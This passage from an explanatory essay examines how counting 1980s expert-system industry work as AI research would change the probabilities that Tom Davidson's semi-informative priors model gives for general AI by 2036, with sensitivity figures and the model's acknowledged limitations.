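Even counting every rule-writer as a full researcher lowers the chance by only 1.2 percentage points. Most of the drop comes from having fewer future trials. With a bigger total in 2020, the same amount of new work is a smaller percentage increase, so the number of trials by 2036 falls from 168 to 143. The number of failed trials rises only from 671 to 703.

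The effect is smaller still if the total in 2020 was 400,000 researcher-years instead of 80,000. Counting the work at full weight then lowers the chance only to 7.7%. With the weights suggested for each kind of work, the research adds up to slightly less than the amount in the second row of the table. Some of it is probably already in the 80,000, about 3,200 of which fall between 1980 and 1992 at 11% growth.

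Other inputs matter much more. With the same growth rate, Davidson gets about 3% if the first year of work had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and 13% if it had a 1 in 100 chance. Changing the growth rate from 7% to 21% moves the result from 6% to 11%. His overall estimate, also about 8%, combines this researcher-year version with others based on calendar years and computing power. He gives it an initial weight of 30%, so the 1980s would move the overall estimate by less than half a percentage point.

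A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, called the model useless because AI development has no clear "first trial". Davidson accepts that the trials aren't literally real but argues that the results depend mainly on the chosen inputs. A more serious limitation in 2026, which he acknowledges, is that the model leaves out all evidence about how close AI systems are to general AI. There doesn't seem to be an updated version. The 2026 articles on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page are about other subjects, such as how AI systems should behave.

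The weights would have mattered far more to a forecaster just after the boom. On the same assumptions, the field's total at the end of 1992 was about 4,300 researcher-years without the industry, and the model would have given a 9% chance of general AI within 16 years. Counting all 29,000 technical person-years as research would have cut this to about 2%, while a weight of 0.1 would have given 7%. A forecaster in 1993 who accepted the industry's description of itself as an AI industry would therefore have got much too low a probability from the model.
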